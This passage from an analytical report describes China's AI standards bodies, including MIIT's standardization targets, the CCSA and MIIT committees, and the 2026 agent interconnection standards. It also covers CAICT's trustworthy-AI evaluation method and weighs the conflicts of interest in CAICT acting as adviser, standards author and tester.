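AIIA can publish specifications, but formal standards come from official committees. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from MIIT and three other government bodies, set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and a goal of China helping to write at least 20 international ones. The planned standards cover seven areas, including safety, and range from chips and training data to agents.

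Two committees share much of the work on AI standards in MIIT's sector. CCSA, the telecoms standards association, set up its AI committee, TC602, in March 2018, and MIIT created MIIT/TC1 in December 2024. According to SESEC (2025), TC602 does early research on standards for industries such as telecoms, finance and cars, while MIIT/TC1 drafts and revises the ministry's own industry standards. They review proposals together early on, which should keep them from writing duplicate standards.

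Wang's known CCSA post is on the wireless committee. Other AI work at CCSA goes through committees she is not known to lead. In April 2026, for example, CCSA's group on phones and other devices discussed a draft security standard for AI devices, as CAICT (2026) reported. The wireless committee would be the natural place for Chinese standards on AI in the 6G radio link, but the technology is too new for her role in that work to be clear yet.

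CAICT also has a rival in standards for AI agents, an area where it has an interest but does not control the main set of rules. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, together with a national committee on AI standards, presented and promoted the seven national standards for connecting agents that came out in June 2026, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*. These standards cover matters such as how an agent proves its identity, describes its abilities, finds other agents and calls on tools. More than 70 companies, universities and institutes helped to write them.

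### How CAICT evaluates trustworthy AI

CAICT also tests AI systems and company practices against its own criteria. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang Yuntao (2023) presented the method as a way to turn ethical principles into something engineers can check. He complained that programmers find ethical problems hard to solve, and that some scholars suspect companies of publishing principles only to improve their image.

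Each of the five criteria leads to checks during design, development and operation. A shopping app's recommendation system, one of the kinds of software the slides discuss, shows how this could work. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Criterion | Check during development | Possible question for a shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Security and robustness tests | Can fake clicks push a product up the list? |
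| Transparent and explainable | Assessment of explanations | Can a customer find out why a product appeared? |
| Data protection | Review of how the company collects, uses and stores data | Does the company keep browsing histories secure? |
| Clear responsibility | Traceability test | Can engineers work out what caused a bad result? |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fairness test | Do some customers get worse results than others? |

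The evaluator first needs evidence, so under the framework a company should keep logs of what users did, what material the system had to choose from and what it recommended, along with records of how the company trained the system. With these, an evaluator could trace a recommendation from the customer's screen back to the data behind it. But the slides do not list the documents a company must hand over.

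Next, testers could check robustness by feeding the system false or unusual data to see whether its recommendations go wrong. They could check fairness by comparing results for different groups of customers. Some checks concern the company more than the software, such as whether customers can complain and whether staff can step in when the system keeps showing someone the same kind of thing. The company might then give some products less weight or mix in other categories.

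The last step is a result, but the slides include no pass mark, no grading scale and no example of a company that failed. Without these, it is hard to know how much "trustworthy" means when a company uses the word after an evaluation.

The evaluation appears to be voluntary. Wang Yuntao presented it as good practice for companies and cited no law requiring it. Chinese law does require some other steps in the framework, such as registering certain algorithms with the government. Even a voluntary test can become hard to refuse if customers or officials start to expect it.

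### Adviser, author and examiner

CAICT's roles can conflict. In its *新基建产品手册* (2020), a catalogue of its work for local governments and companies, CAICT described itself as a research body directly under MIIT that supports the ministry on strategy, policy, standards, testing and certification. It also helps run an alliance that includes many of the companies it might test.

This creates several conflicts of interest. The institute can advise the ministry to promote a kind of test that the institute itself offers. Large AIIA members can help shape criteria that suit their own products, and smaller competitors then have to meet them. CAICT may also hesitate to fail a company whose cooperation it needs for the next specification, or whose success the ministry wants. And if the criteria leave out an important risk, the people running the tests have little reason to point this out, because their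 colleagues wrote the criteria.

Still, there is a good case for combining the roles. Few people know both how to write a technical standard and how to test for it, and testing shows where a standard is vague or impossible to meet. China's 4G trials worked this way, and the institute failed five of nine chip designers in 2012 despite its close ties to the industry.

That precedent applies only partly to AI. Any competent laboratory can repeat a test of whether a 4G phone connects to another company's base station, but whether a recommendation system is judged fair depends much more on who chose the measure and where they set the limit. Companies abroad also had to build to the same 3GPP specifications, which gave outsiders a reason to check the Chinese results, while CAICT's trustworthy AI criteria have no comparable outside check.

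None of this is evidence that CAICT has passed a system it should have failed. The conflict between CAICT's roles would matter less if it published its pass marks and failure rates, and if laboratories that neither wrote the criteria nor depend on AIIA's members could repeat its tests. As a vice president, Wang helps manage the institute, but no source shows that she supervises its AI evaluations.
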